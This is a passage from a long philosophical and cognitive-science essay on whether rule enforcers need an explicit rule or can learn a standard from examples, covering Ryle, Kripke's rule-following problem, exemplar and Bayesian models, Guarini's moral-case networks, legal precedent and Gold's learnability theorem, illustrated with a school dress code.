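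These findings support the claim that people can judge and act competently without being able to say why. They are much weaker evidence for pattern completion, because a person who unconsciously applied a definite rule might be just as unable to explain her judgment. Leibo and colleagues label two other claims as conjectures, that groups tend to keep their established norms and that newcomers adopt them, and they leave open how the network learns. In the earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they add that they do not mean to describe how people "really are", and that a theory can only be judged by its usefulness. By that standard, even a very successful model would not establish what happens in an enforcer's mind.

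### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction. They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of riding is a way for you to ride. You must also think of that way practically, as something to do, and not merely as something you have seen in a diagram. On this view, the supply teacher knows that a certain way of telling coats from cardigans works for her. This is still knowledge of a fact, even if she can identify the way only by saying "like this".

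They also replied to Ryle's regress argument, which assumes that people have to perform a separate act of considering a fact before they can use it. Someone who turns a doorknob and walks through uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without needing to think about it first. If knowledge of facts can guide people without such an act, the regress never starts. Paul Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, also questions whether Ryle had found two types of knowledge.

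Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. If a skilled person has to think of a fact in the right way, she argues, someone must still explain what makes it the right way. If the answer is that the knowledge simply comes into play when the person needs it, it is unclear why the person needs the knowledge as well as the skill. Tanney also finds arguments from ordinary English unconvincing. Her dog Rasteau learned to sit on command, and she can say either that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should. She means the same thing by both, and neither credits him with a grasp of propositions.

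Ryle thought that knowing facts depends on knowing how to use them. A man may have memorised a list of distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley. If someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, and he cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle would say that he no longer really knows the distance on his list.

Stanley and Williamson's answer works well against the claim that a thought must come before every intelligent act. It works less well against Wittgenstein, who was asking what a rule requires, not what people do before they follow it. Their view also gives little support to anyone who wants enforcers to have a written policy, because the knowledge they describe need not be in words. Both sides can agree that the supply teacher judges well without a statement of the rule, but they disagree about whether her skill consists in knowing something true about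 how to judge. If it does, the case for saying that she represents the standard internally is stronger, but Tanney is right to ask what this adds to a description of her skill. Answering that question would require evidence about what goes on inside the teacher, which philosophers cannot supply by analysing the verb "to know".

### Doubts about norms "implicit in practice"

The social theorist Stephen Turner argued against the idea of a shared practice. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he argued that nobody had explained how the members of a group could all acquire the same tacit thing when each had learned from different experiences. He thought individual habits that fit together well enough would account for the same behaviour. In *Explaining the Normative* (2010), he argued that social scientists can explain what people do and believe without appealing to a special realm of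 norms.

On Turner's account, the head of year, the supply teacher and the caretaker may all stop pupils in parkas without sharing an implicit norm. Each has a separate habit, and the habits happen to agree on parkas but can differ on an unfamiliar garment, such as a hooded blanket. In *Making Meaning*, Jaakko Reinikainen (2024) writes that he began his dissertation as a supporter of Brandom, but that Turner's work was the main thing that convinced him to abandon the idea of norms implicit in practices.

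Brandom's defenders can reply that people's habits agree because people keep correcting each other. Teachers overrule one another and pupils complain about unequal treatment, so anyone whose habits drift too far will be told. Their habits can therefore agree without an identical hidden object in each person. This reply is reasonable for garments that turn up every week, but it helps less with the first hooded blanket, because nobody has yet corrected anyone about it.

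Salis reports a different objection from Anandi Hattiangadi. Brandom's stick-wielding creatures have no concepts, so they have only a tendency to hit each other in certain circumstances. Suppose John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma later hits him. Nothing in the blow shows which commitment she takes him to have broken. An observer could describe her as punishing a particular mistake, but then the norm would depend on that explicit description, and it was supposed to exist before anyone could describe it.

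Salis replies with a distinction from Joseph Heath. An external sanction works by hurting or rewarding people, while an internal one changes their standing within the practice, as exclusion from the festival does. Emma's blow counts as a sanction only because she and John have expectations of each other. Participants in the practice already know what a sanction is for, and the question seems unanswerable only to an outsider. This is plausible for people who share a language, but it is hard to say what such knowledge would be in creatures without concepts. Salis accepts that the account treats norms as basic and does not explain them in other terms.

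In *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, Heath calls the first chapter of Brandom's book, which contains this account of norms, one of its most unsatisfactory sections. According to Salis, he also observes that familiar sanctions look external. A parent who refuses to pass a dish until the child asks nicely is withholding something the child wants. But Heath is trying to repair the theory more than to refute it. On his reading, Brandom assumes that participants in a practice already implicitly grasp what it is to obey a rule. This helps Brandom against Hattiangadi, but it also brings him closer to those who say that enforcers must grasp the rule. The remaining difference is that Brandom does not think the grasp has to begin as a thought about what the rule requires.

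### What the regress leaves open

The regress shows that not every application of a rule can rest on a further stated rule. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates this with a set of instructions that call for a screwdriver. The reader has to know what a screw is and how to use the tool, and if this always took more instructions, they would never end. So at least some skills must work without guidance. This conclusion is modest, because an enforcer can still rely on a stated rule in every case. A customs officer may look up the tariff for every parcel and depend on it completely, as long as she can read the table and recognise what is in the box.

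The regress also does not prove that a skilled enforcer has no internal representation of the rule. A pocket calculator adds because of the way its circuits work, and it does not need another rule to tell it how to use them. An enforcer might represent a standard in much the same way, as a state that produces verdicts without anyone having to read or interpret it. Ryle dismissed "implicit" knowledge of rules as an evasion, because a fool could have the knowledge and still perform badly. This is a good objection to the idea of an unspoken sentence stored in the mind, but it has less force against a state that by definition causes the enforcer's verdicts, because a fool whose verdicts were mostly wrong would not have that state. Anyone who claims that an enforcer has such a state would still have to show that it represents this standard and not another that has so far agreed with it.

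The regress also leaves open how an enforcer acquires the skill. Ryle thought that people learn through exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by examples and precepts. He did not regard the precepts as essential. He described a clever cook who had never considered any general truth about cooking, though other people had presumably criticised her dishes.

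## The view that examples are enough

Ryle's cook improved because other people criticised her dishes, but Ryle did not explain how criticism of one dish changes the next. People who think examples are enough try to explain this by saying that an enforcer remembers past cases and their verdicts, compares each new case with them, and favours the verdict that went with the most similar cases. They do not try to write down what a kind person knows, which McDowell thought nobody could do. Their procedure for comparing cases contains no sentence about coats or cruelty, but they do write it down, so anyone can run it on a computer and check which cases it gets wrong.

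### Judging by similarity

The best-known formula of this kind is the generalised context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. *The generalized context model* (2012) explains the theory that people store individual examples of a category in memory and classify a new object by its similarity to them, without having to work out what the examples have in common.

The model treats each object as a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as size or colour. If d is the distance between two objects, their similarity is e^(−c × d), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical objects have a similarity of 1. The chance of a particular verdict is the sum of the new object's similarities to the stored cases that received that verdict, divided by the sum of its similarities to all the stored cases.

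Suppose a teacher remembers three outfits. The school accepted two, at distances 1 and 2 from a new pupil's outfit, and rejected the third, at distance 1. If c is 1, the accepted outfits have similarities of 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to 0.503, and the rejected outfit has a similarity of 0.368. The chance that the teacher accepts the new outfit is the accepted outfits' share of the total similarity, 0.503 / 0.871, or about 58 per cent. The two outfits at distance 1 cancel out, so the more distant one raises the chance above 50 per cent.

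The chance of acceptance also depends on c. If c were 0, all three outfits would count equally and the chance would be two in three. If it were 3, the distant outfit would hardly count and the chance would fall to 51 per cent. The higher c is, the more the teacher relies on the outfits most like the new one rather than on past decisions as a whole.

The formula can explain why people easily classify a typical member of a category even when they have never seen that member before. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that a prototype, the most typical member, resembles many stored examples, while any one of those examples may closely resemble only itself. The teacher would therefore find it easy to stop a plain black overcoat even if every coat she remembered was unusual in some way.

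A memory that stores only individual cases can still produce a summary of them. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, simulated a memory in which every experience leaves a separate trace. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns their combined content. When the cue was a category's name, the simulation produced a prototype of that category. An enforcer with such a memory could describe a typical forbidden garment if a pupil asked.

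### What makes two cases similar

A parka is like a cardigan in having sleeves and like a tent in keeping out rain. To measure the distance between two cases, the formula therefore needs a list of the features that count and a weight for each. Critics object that the list and weights may already contain part of the standard, before the enforcer compares any cases.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2010) argues in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that comparisons need some general limits on relevance, though he doubts that these must amount to a complete rule. He points out that any two people have infinitely many things in common, since neither is identical to one fish, to two fish, and so on without end. By a similar argument, they also differ in infinitely many ways.

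The hooded blanket shows how much those limits matter. Suppose an enforcer remembers a parka that the school stopped and a cardigan that it allowed, and notices only whether a garment has a hood and whether people wear it outdoors. The blanket has a hood, like the parka, but people don't wear it outdoors, which makes it similar to the cardigan. If each difference adds 1 to the distance and c is 1, the blanket has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance. If a difference in hoods adds 1.8 and one in outdoor use adds 0.2, the chance falls to 17 per cent. Swapping those two weights raises it to 83 per cent.

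The caretaker and the supply teacher could therefore remember the same garments, apply the same formula, and still reach opposite verdicts. The school's standard includes the fact that hoods do not matter, and in this example the weights encode that fact.

Defenders can reply that the enforcer learns the weights from examples as well. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity changes as people learn to shift their attention among features. On their account, this can explain behaviour that looks like rule-following, because someone who attends almost entirely to one feature will act much like someone applying a rule about it. A caretaker who saw a hooded cardigan marked "allowed" and a hoodless overcoat marked "forbidden" would have reason to pay less attention to hoods. But both coats that the teachers stopped in the first week had hoods, so those cases could not have taught him this. And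 an enforcer that has learned to attend to outdoor use may have an internal representation of the rule, even though it learned only from cases.

Some experiments suggest that people do not always generalise by similarity. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 study by Casale and colleagues in which people learned to sort items into two groups, then sorted new items that were far from the ones they had practised on but separated by the same boundary. They continued to sort correctly when the boundary was easy to put into words, usually because it depended on a single feature, but their learning did not carry over when it was hard to put into words. If the same is true of enforcers, one who has found the rule can keep applying it after fashions change, when one who relies on resemblance may start to make mistakes.

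Researchers disagree about whether generalising from examples requires a separate rule-based process. Taylor and her colleagues set out to decide whether people build summaries of their experiences or compare separate memories when they need to. They agreed that both theories are probably right, perhaps under different conditions. It can also be hard to tell from people's answers which theory is right. In *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, Maddox and Ashby (1993) tested a model that draws a boundary between categories against models that compare stored examples. When each category's examples followed a bell-shaped distribution and the best boundary was a straight line, the boundary model and one of the example-based models explained people's responses about equally well.

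### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, reached a similar view by thinking about moral reasons. Particularism denies that moral judgement depends on general principles. In *A particularistic moral mind*, Marrone (2021), a critic of particularism, reports that for Dancy a person who acts morally is not someone who has moral principles.

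Dancy argues mainly from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another, depending on what else is true. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action seem to work the same way. People's enjoyment of a party is a reason to hold it, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public hanging makes the hanging worse. If reasons behave like this, a code that lists what counts for and against an act will eventually give the wrong answer.

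Judging by similarity can handle such reversals. Suppose an enforcer has learned from these four garments:

| Garment | Waterproof | Hood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| Plastic science apron | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Choir robe | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Woollen overcoat | No | No | Stopped |

If each difference adds 1 to the distance and c is 1, adding a hood lowers a waterproof garment's chance of acceptance from 61 to 39 per cent, but raises a non-waterproof garment's chance from 39 to 61 per cent. This happens because the formula multiplies similarities across features. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes that two items are then highly similar only if they are alike in every feature. If similarity were a count of matching features, every garment in this example would have a 50 per cent chance.

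One rule fits the table: stop a garment if it has both features or neither. The table therefore does not show that the enforcer could do without a rule. Holism rules out principles in which each feature always counts in the same direction, but it allows more complicated ones. Guarini makes this reply about promises. A promise usually gives a person a reason to act, but not if someone extracted it by threats, and the principle can include that exception. He asks whether the list of exceptions would be short enough for a person to think through. He doubts that anyone could list them all in non-moral terms, since even a promise to take a child to a parade is acceptable from her father but not from a stranger. According to Guarini, much of the disagreement with Dancy is about how long and complicated a principle can become before it stops being useful for reasoning.

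According to Guarini, Dancy's critics Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith also asked how people could learn right from wrong without principles. Their argument bears on whether any learnable pattern is a rule. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning is possible.

### Moral knowledge as prototypes

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who studied the brain sciences, had already been developing that idea. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs. Churchland described a network that learned to distinguish faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a few named people from each other. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity in the network's middle layer, which can be plotted as a point. After training,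 the points for faces lie in one region and those for other things in another. The face region contains smaller regions for men and women, with a typical point for each person.

Churchland proposed that moral knowledge has the same structure. On this account, childhood training divides a space of possible brain states into regions. Morally important acts fall in one region, which separates good acts from bad and contains smaller regions for lying, cheating or betrayal. A person recognises a betrayal when their pattern of brain activity is close enough to the prototype of betrayal. Unlike Nosofsky's theory, this account does not require the network to keep its training cases once they have shaped its connections. On both accounts, however, a person can judge a new case without a general statement of what betrayal is.

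The proposal gives a neat account of moral disagreement. Someone who hears a trivial insult about a friend may wonder whether to tell the friend, because silence resembles both kindness and a lack of candour. Two people arguing about the case will each point to the features that make it look more like the prototype they favour. Churchland also expected a narrow range of training examples to produce distorted categories, much as the examples from the first week of term led to the caretaker's rule about hoods.

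In *Rules*, Churchland argues that a living creature with a great many rules could not find and apply the relevant ones in time to act. Like the regress of rules, this is an argument against the view that people consult a mental list of rules, but not against the view that a rule is built into the connections.

Andy Clark accepted much of Churchland's picture but thought it undervalued language. In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), he argued that moral maxims summarise a skilled person's knowledge poorly but help people solve moral problems together. Two moderators who had each learned to recognise cruel jokes from examples might disagree over a new one. A sentence such as "the target never agreed to this" would help them find out why, even if neither had used it to reach a verdict. On Clark's view, examples may be enough for a single enforcer but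 not for a group that has to agree.

### A network that learned from moral cases

Churchland's map of moral space was a conjecture. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested Dancy's suggestion by training a small network on moral cases without giving it any moral principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini used 22 training cases, each a few phrases long. Guarini labelled Jack killing Jill as permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved, and impermissible in one where Jack makes a lot of money.

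Guarini then gave the network 38 further cases, and Wallach describes its verdicts as "relatively good". The verdicts also depended on the choice of training cases. Unless those cases showed Jack and Jill doing the same things and labelled them the same way, the network could become biased towards men or women. People know without being told that the killer's sex is irrelevant, but the network could learn this only from matched cases.

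These results support Dancy to some extent, because the network classified cases that were not in its training set. But those cases differed little from the training cases. For a later version, described in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini built every case from the same small set of parts. In each one, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives drawn from a list of six and consequences from a list of eight. The network processed each case one phrase at a time, using a record of its earlier activity as a kind of working memory. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

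Nobody specified for this network which cases resembled each other. It arranged them itself as a by-product of learning the verdicts, with the permissible cases on one side and the impermissible ones on the other. Guarini thinks children may come to recognise similarities in much the same way, since adults seldom teach them what is similar to what. This is a good answer to the objection that someone must supply the measure of similarity, but a weaker answer to the objection that someone must choose the features, because Guarini had described every case in terms of who did what, why, and with what result. If the descriptions had also included irrelevant details, such as the weather or the colour of Jill's shoes, the network would have had to learn to ignore them.

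His training method also gave the network extra information. The network learned much better when it received a verdict on each part of a case as the case built up, and some versions could not learn at all from a single verdict at the end. Giving one verdict on "Jill kills Jack" and another after a motive is added comes close to telling the network what difference the motive makes.

Guarini concluded in 2006 that a network might classify cases without principles, but his main reservation was that reclassifying them was more of a problem. According to Wallach, the network could not produce a principle or a reason for its verdicts, and Guarini thought that more sophisticated moral machines would need to. Suppose a teacher has stopped a grey fleece and allowed a blue one. If a pupil complains, the teacher can compare the two cases, see that only the colour differs, decide that colour is irrelevant,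 and change one of her decisions. The network, like the caretaker, could not detect such a conflict by itself.

The later version contained a conflict of this sort. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson, a person wakes to find that kidnappers have connected her to a violinist, who will die if she disconnects herself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden but to forbid killing for the same reason. The network forbade a killing that freed Jill from an imposed burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. Yet its own arrangement of cases placed this killing closer to the permitted cases than to the forbidden ones.

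Guarini suggests that something similar may happen in people who oppose abortion after rape until they hear the violinist argument. They may already sense that the cases are alike, and the argument makes them conscious of it. In the network, the likeness could appear only in its internal activity, and a further process would be needed to detect the mismatch and determine the response. The finding also depends on how distance is measured. Guarini used a measure that accounts for how widely each group of cases spreads, and he notes that using straight-line distance can change which group a case is closest to.

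Guarini also came to doubt that the network vindicated Dancy. He thought its behaviour was best described by saying that killing counts against an act and escaping an imposed burden counts in its favour, by amounts that vary from case to case. If he is right, the network had learned something like a set of principles from cases alone. This would support the view that an enforcer can learn from examples, but undermine the claim that what it learns is nothing like a rule. Guarini's cases were very simple. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, found that larger classifiers trained on written moral stories did substantially worse on altered versions of them.

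### Reasoning from precedent

For centuries, judges in common-law countries have decided new cases by comparing them with old ones. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), Edward Levi called this reasoning by example. A judge sees a similarity between an earlier case and the present one, states the rule involved in the earlier case, and applies it to the present one. Levi stressed that the rule changes, because the later judge decides which similarities matter and need not accept the earlier judge's account of them.

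One of Levi's examples is the law on dangerous products. Nineteenth-century courts generally let injured people sue a manufacturer only if they had bought the product directly from it. In 1852 a New York court made an exception for a poison that its maker had labelled as a harmless medicine. Later judges had to decide whether a badly built scaffold or an exploding coffee urn was dangerous in the same way. In 1916 the court decided that a car with a defective wheel was dangerous in that way too. By then little remained of the original restriction, and nobody could have inferred the final rule from the poison case.

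Levi only partly supports the view that examples are enough, because the judges he describes do state rules. However, they derive these rules by comparing cases and revise them when they meet the next case. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo similarly observes that a precedent can serve as an example or as a rule, and that the two are hard to separate. He adds that when past cases support several rules equally well, judges choose between them by appealing to justice, policy or principle.

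The philosopher John Horty has worked out more precisely how a decision can bind later judges when nobody has stated a general rule. In his models, a case consists of factors, each of which favours one side. The idea comes from research on computer models of legal argument, including Kevin Ashley's work on trade secrets. One factor in Ashley's work is that the company suing had told outsiders its secret, which favours the defendant.

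On the simplest model, a past decision binds any new case that has every factor that favoured the winning side and no new factor that favours the losing side. Suppose that in October the head of year stops a jacket that is waterproof and padded, which are reasons to stop it, but bears the school crest, which is a reason to allow it. In November a pupil arrives in a jacket that is waterproof, padded and hooded, also with the crest. If a hood is another reason to stop a garment, she can tell without ever defining outdoor clothing that she must stop this one too, because every reason she had in October still applies and nothing new favours the pupil.

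If the heating has failed, there is a new reason to allow the jacket, so the October decision no longer binds her. It also doesn't bind her if the jacket is thin, because one of the original reasons for stopping it no longer applies. She may still stop either jacket, but she has to make a new decision, which will bind her in future.

Horty's other main model gives weight to the reason for a decision. If the head of year said in October that she was stopping the jacket because it was waterproof, she ranked that reason above the crest. She would then have to stop a thin waterproof jacket with a crest as well, unless something else favoured the pupil. A decision covers more cases when it comes with a reason, which gives some support to the view that enforcers should explain their decisions.

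Training on examples does not ensure that an enforcer respects precedent in either sense. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes how the psychologist Joseph Austerweil questioned Delphi, an early system that the Allen Institute for AI trained on people's moral judgements. Delphi approved of killing one person to save 100 others, but not of killing one to save 101. Whether or not such a killing is right, the case for it is at least as strong when it saves an extra life. The result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a model can learn from many verdicts without learning how they constrain one another.

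Horty's judges avoid this mistake because they already know which side each factor favours. Without that knowledge, the October decision would bind the head of year only when a pupil wore an identical jacket. The factors must therefore include part of the standard, while the decisions settle how to balance factors that conflict. Supporters of the view can accept this and still argue that an enforcer needs to represent much less than the whole standard, since a list of relevant considerations is much shorter than a complete dress code. They could add that an enforcer might learn the list from earlier cases.

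Dancy would question whether there is such a list, because Horty's comparison requires each factor always to count in the same direction. On most jackets the school crest is a reason for leniency. But if the school also issued crested fleeces for outdoor matches, the crest would be a reason to stop a fleece. The head of year could then no longer rely on the crest alone to tell whether a new case was at least as strong as the October one.

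## Whether a finite set of examples can settle a new case

However many garments a school has judged, two standards can agree on all of them and disagree about the next one. Suppose the teachers describe each garment by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a hood. That gives 1,024 possible kinds of garment. If the teachers have judged 100 kinds, 924 are left. Each way of assigning verdicts to those 924 is a standard that fits the school's record perfectly, and the number of such standards has 279 digits.

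A finite set of examples can fit several rules that give different answers in a new case. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, use the series 2, 4, 8. Most people would write 16 next, because they would take the rule to be doubling. Someone who thought the rule was to add 2 and 4 in turn would write 10. A suitable formula can make any number come fourth, and one cubic formula gives 7,004.

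### Addition and "quus"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presented a sceptical argument about whether past examples can settle a new case. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is their sum, and otherwise it is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both meanings. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use of "plus".

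The head of year could face the same sceptic. Suppose she has stopped every coat pupils have worn to lessons, and none of those coats had a battery-powered heater. Her verdicts fit both a ban on all outdoor clothing and a ban on outdoor clothing without a battery. If a pupil then arrives in a heated coat, only the first standard would forbid it.

The sceptic asks which fact about the head of year makes stopping the heated coat the verdict that her standard required. He accepts the predictions that she will stop it and that most people will answer 125, and he even allows her perfect knowledge of her own past behaviour and thoughts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) distinguishes this problem from David Hume's older doubt about whether the past is a guide to the future. Hume's doubt is about evidence, whereas Kripke's is about whether her past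 use of a word gave it a meaning that she could now be faithful to.

One reply is that the head of year was disposed to stop heated coats all along. Kripke objected that dispositions explain what people will do, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to let coats through on Friday afternoons, it doesn't follow that her standard allows them then. Another reply is that a plain ban is simpler than one with an exception for batteries. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is.

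Brandom used the same point against the idea that a norm is only a regularity in what people do. On that view, a mistake is a departure from the regular pattern. But a teacher who allows the heated coat breaks the pattern of stopping outdoor clothing and fits the pattern of stopping outdoor clothing without batteries. Brandom called this problem gerrymandering. The school's past punishments do not settle which pattern is the norm, because they fit both too.

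### The community's answer

Kripke accepted that no fact about an individual answers the sceptic, and offered a different account of what people do when they call an answer correct. On his account, when people say that a child has learned to add, they accept her into a community whose members mostly give the same answers and correct anyone who does not. They would stop trusting her with sums if she began answering 5. Similarly, a teacher who allowed the heated coat would be wrong because her colleagues would overrule her. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's view, but few scholars agree that it was.

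The main objection is that the community's history is finite too. If none of the staff has ever judged a heated coat, their past agreement fits both standards. Kripke's defenders could appeal to what the staff would say if they met one, but Kripke had rejected this appeal to dispositions in the case of one person. The defenders could instead accept that nothing settles the matter until the staff react. But then the first teacher to judge a heated coat is neither right nor wrong at the time, which is hard to believe about an ordinary coat with a battery in the pocket.

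The answer describes something people rely on in practice, because colleagues and appeal panels can respond to a case nobody foresaw. Barman and colleagues point out that a language model being evaluated has no such help. It is tested against a benchmark, a fixed record of people's judgements about fixed cases. They add that even where a community determines which answer is correct, this does not explain what ability lets someone produce it.

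### Learning from good conduct alone

Even if something makes one standard correct, an enforcer that learns from examples still has to find out which standard it is. This is much harder if all the examples show acceptable conduct. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved the classic result on this problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He was studying how a learner could work out a language from its sentences, but his theorem applies to any standard that divides cases into correct and incorrect.

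Gold's learner receives correct examples one at a time and guesses the standard after each. The examples can come in any order and can repeat, as long as every correct example eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right guess after some finite time and never changes it, even if it cannot detect that it has done so.

At a hypothetical school, every blazer has at least one badge. The dress code may set any maximum from one upward, or no maximum. A learner sees only blazers that the code allows. Gold's theorem implies that no learning method will succeed for all of these possible codes.

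Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simple version of the proof. Someone who wants to defeat the learner shows it one-badge blazers until it guesses "at most one", then adds two-badge blazers until it guesses "at most two", and so on. If the learner fails to make the next guess, they keep showing it the same kinds of blazer for ever, and it never learns the code that allows exactly those. If it makes every guess, it sees blazers with every number of badges, so the right answer is "no limit", but it never stops changing its guess.

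The proof works for any learner, however clever and whatever its starting assumptions. The difficulty arises because each code contains the one before and another code contains them all. Johnson stresses that it has nothing to do with how complicated a single code is. If the school were certain to have a limit on badges, a learner could succeed by always guessing the largest number it had seen.

Forbidden examples also remove the difficulty. A learner that sees both permitted and forbidden blazers can guess "no limit" until it sees a forbidden one. After that, it guesses that the limit is one less than the smallest number of badges it has seen forbidden. Eventually it will see a blazer with exactly one badge over the limit, and from then on its guess will be right.

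Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a version of Gold's result for enforcement. Their detector must decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. If it is trained only on true statements, it can do this for a given collection of possible standards exactly when a learner could identify the right standard from those statements, which is impossible for most collections. Producing acceptable statements is easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that a generator can eventually learn to produce new ones from correct examples alone. It can keep to a narrow range of acceptable statements, while a detector must judge whatever the model produces.

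Karbasi and colleagues showed that detection is always possible in the long run if the training examples also include statements labelled false. But their method only checks whether the model produces any statement that already has a "false" label. It works because every false statement eventually gets a label, so it doesn't help an enforcer judge a statement that nobody has labelled yet.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that a learner given random examples, each labelled correct or incorrect, can identify the right standard from any list of candidates, even an infinite one. Its chance of being wrong falls exponentially as examples accumulate. Once it has identified the standard, the learner can apply it to cases it has never seen. The result assumes that the right standard is on the list and that the labels are accurate.

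### What Gold's theorem leaves possible

Johnson argues that Gold's theorem does not show that children must be born with detailed knowledge of language. Many psychologists and linguists had drawn that conclusion from the theorem because adults seldom tell children which sentences are wrong. Gold required the learner to succeed on every possible sequence of examples, including sequences designed to mislead it. He also required it to identify the language exactly, though he allowed it unlimited time. Children hear fairly normal speech and learn roughly the language around them within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate. Johnson compares the theorem to Kurt Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't matter in ordinary use of a calculator.

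A learner given only good examples can still learn from what is missing. If it had seen thousands of blazers, none with more than five badges, it might reasonably suspect a limit of five. In Gold's setting, however, the absence is not evidence of a limit, because six-badge blazers can be left out of the sequence until the learner has settled on the wrong rule. Choosing the examples at random does not solve the problem by itself. Karbasi and colleagues note that their own negative result also holds for randomly generated data.

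The learner also needs to know something about how often different examples would turn up. Suppose it knows that, if there were no limit, one blazer in ten would have more than five badges. The chance of seeing no such blazer in a hundred would then be about 1 in 38,000. The learner could not prove that there was a limit, but it would have excellent grounds to believe there was one.

### When missing examples count as evidence

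The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths built a general account of learning on this idea in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). A Bayesian learner starts with some confidence in each candidate standard and adjusts it according to how well that standard predicted the examples. If the examples are drawn at random from the cases a standard permits, n examples have a likelihood of (1/size)^n, where size is the number of permitted cases. A standard that permits fewer cases therefore gains more support from each example it fits. Psychologists call this the size principle.

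Suppose a new pupil thinks that the school permits either 10 particular outfits or those 10 and 30 others, and considers the two standards equally likely. The school shows her three photographs, each of a permitted outfit chosen at random, and all three outfits are among the 10. The probability of getting these photographs is (1/10)^3, or 1 in 1,000, under the narrow standard and (1/40)^3, or 1 in 64,000, under the broad one. The odds are now 64 to 1 in favour of the narrow standard. If she owns one of the other 30 outfits, she should put the chance that it is permitted at 1 in 65.

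Now suppose she picks three outfits from her own wardrobe, without knowing the school's standard, and asks about each. If all three are among the 10, the answer will be yes under either standard, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and she is as unsure about her other outfits as before. The two stories could have the same three outfits and answers, and differ only in how the examples were chosen.

Anyone who trains an enforcer on examples needs to consider how they collected them. If a platform labels a random sample of all its posts, a permitted post in the sample does not suggest that posts unlike it are forbidden. The platform's evidence about where the limits lie has to come from the posts labelled as violations.

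The size principle alone cannot pick out the right standard, because it favours standards that permit very little. The narrowest standard that fits the three photographs permits only those three outfits. It gives them a likelihood of (1/3)^3, or 1 in 27, which is about 37 times their likelihood under the 10-outfit standard. A sensible learner rejects this narrow standard because she knew before seeing the photographs that almost no school would have such a code. Her prior beliefs also decide how she treats the ban with an exception for batteries.

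This calculation is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that underdetermination makes learning from examples hopeless. It gives less support to the idea that examples are enough by themselves, since the learner starts with a set of candidate standards and a view about which are plausible. It also does not answer Kripke's question, because it assumes that one candidate is correct and that its terms keep the same meaning in new cases. Barman and colleagues make a similar point about learning in Gold's sense. They think it cannot answer the sceptic because it assumes the constant meanings that he doubts.

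### How people infer the scope of a rule

Psychologists first applied the size principle to how people learn words. If someone uses an unfamiliar word for three Dalmatians, it probably means Dalmatians, because if it meant dogs in general, they would probably have used it for a poodle or a terrier too. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argued that people could work out the scope of moral rules in the same way. The paper aimed to explain why people often treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. Other researchers had explained such distinctions by emotion or by an inborn moral grammar.

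*Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on this work, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of rule violations and then judged new cases. When every example was an action that caused a certain outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions that caused it, but not to failures to prevent it. The experimenters had to include such omissions among the examples to teach participants that the rule covered them too.

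A school rule about fire doors, for example, might be narrow and forbid only propping one open, or broad and also forbid walking past one that someone else had propped open. If walking past would account for half of all violations of the broad rule, and a pupil hears about five violations that all involve propping a door open, the odds favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1. The examples here come from the forbidden cases, but the calculation is the same.

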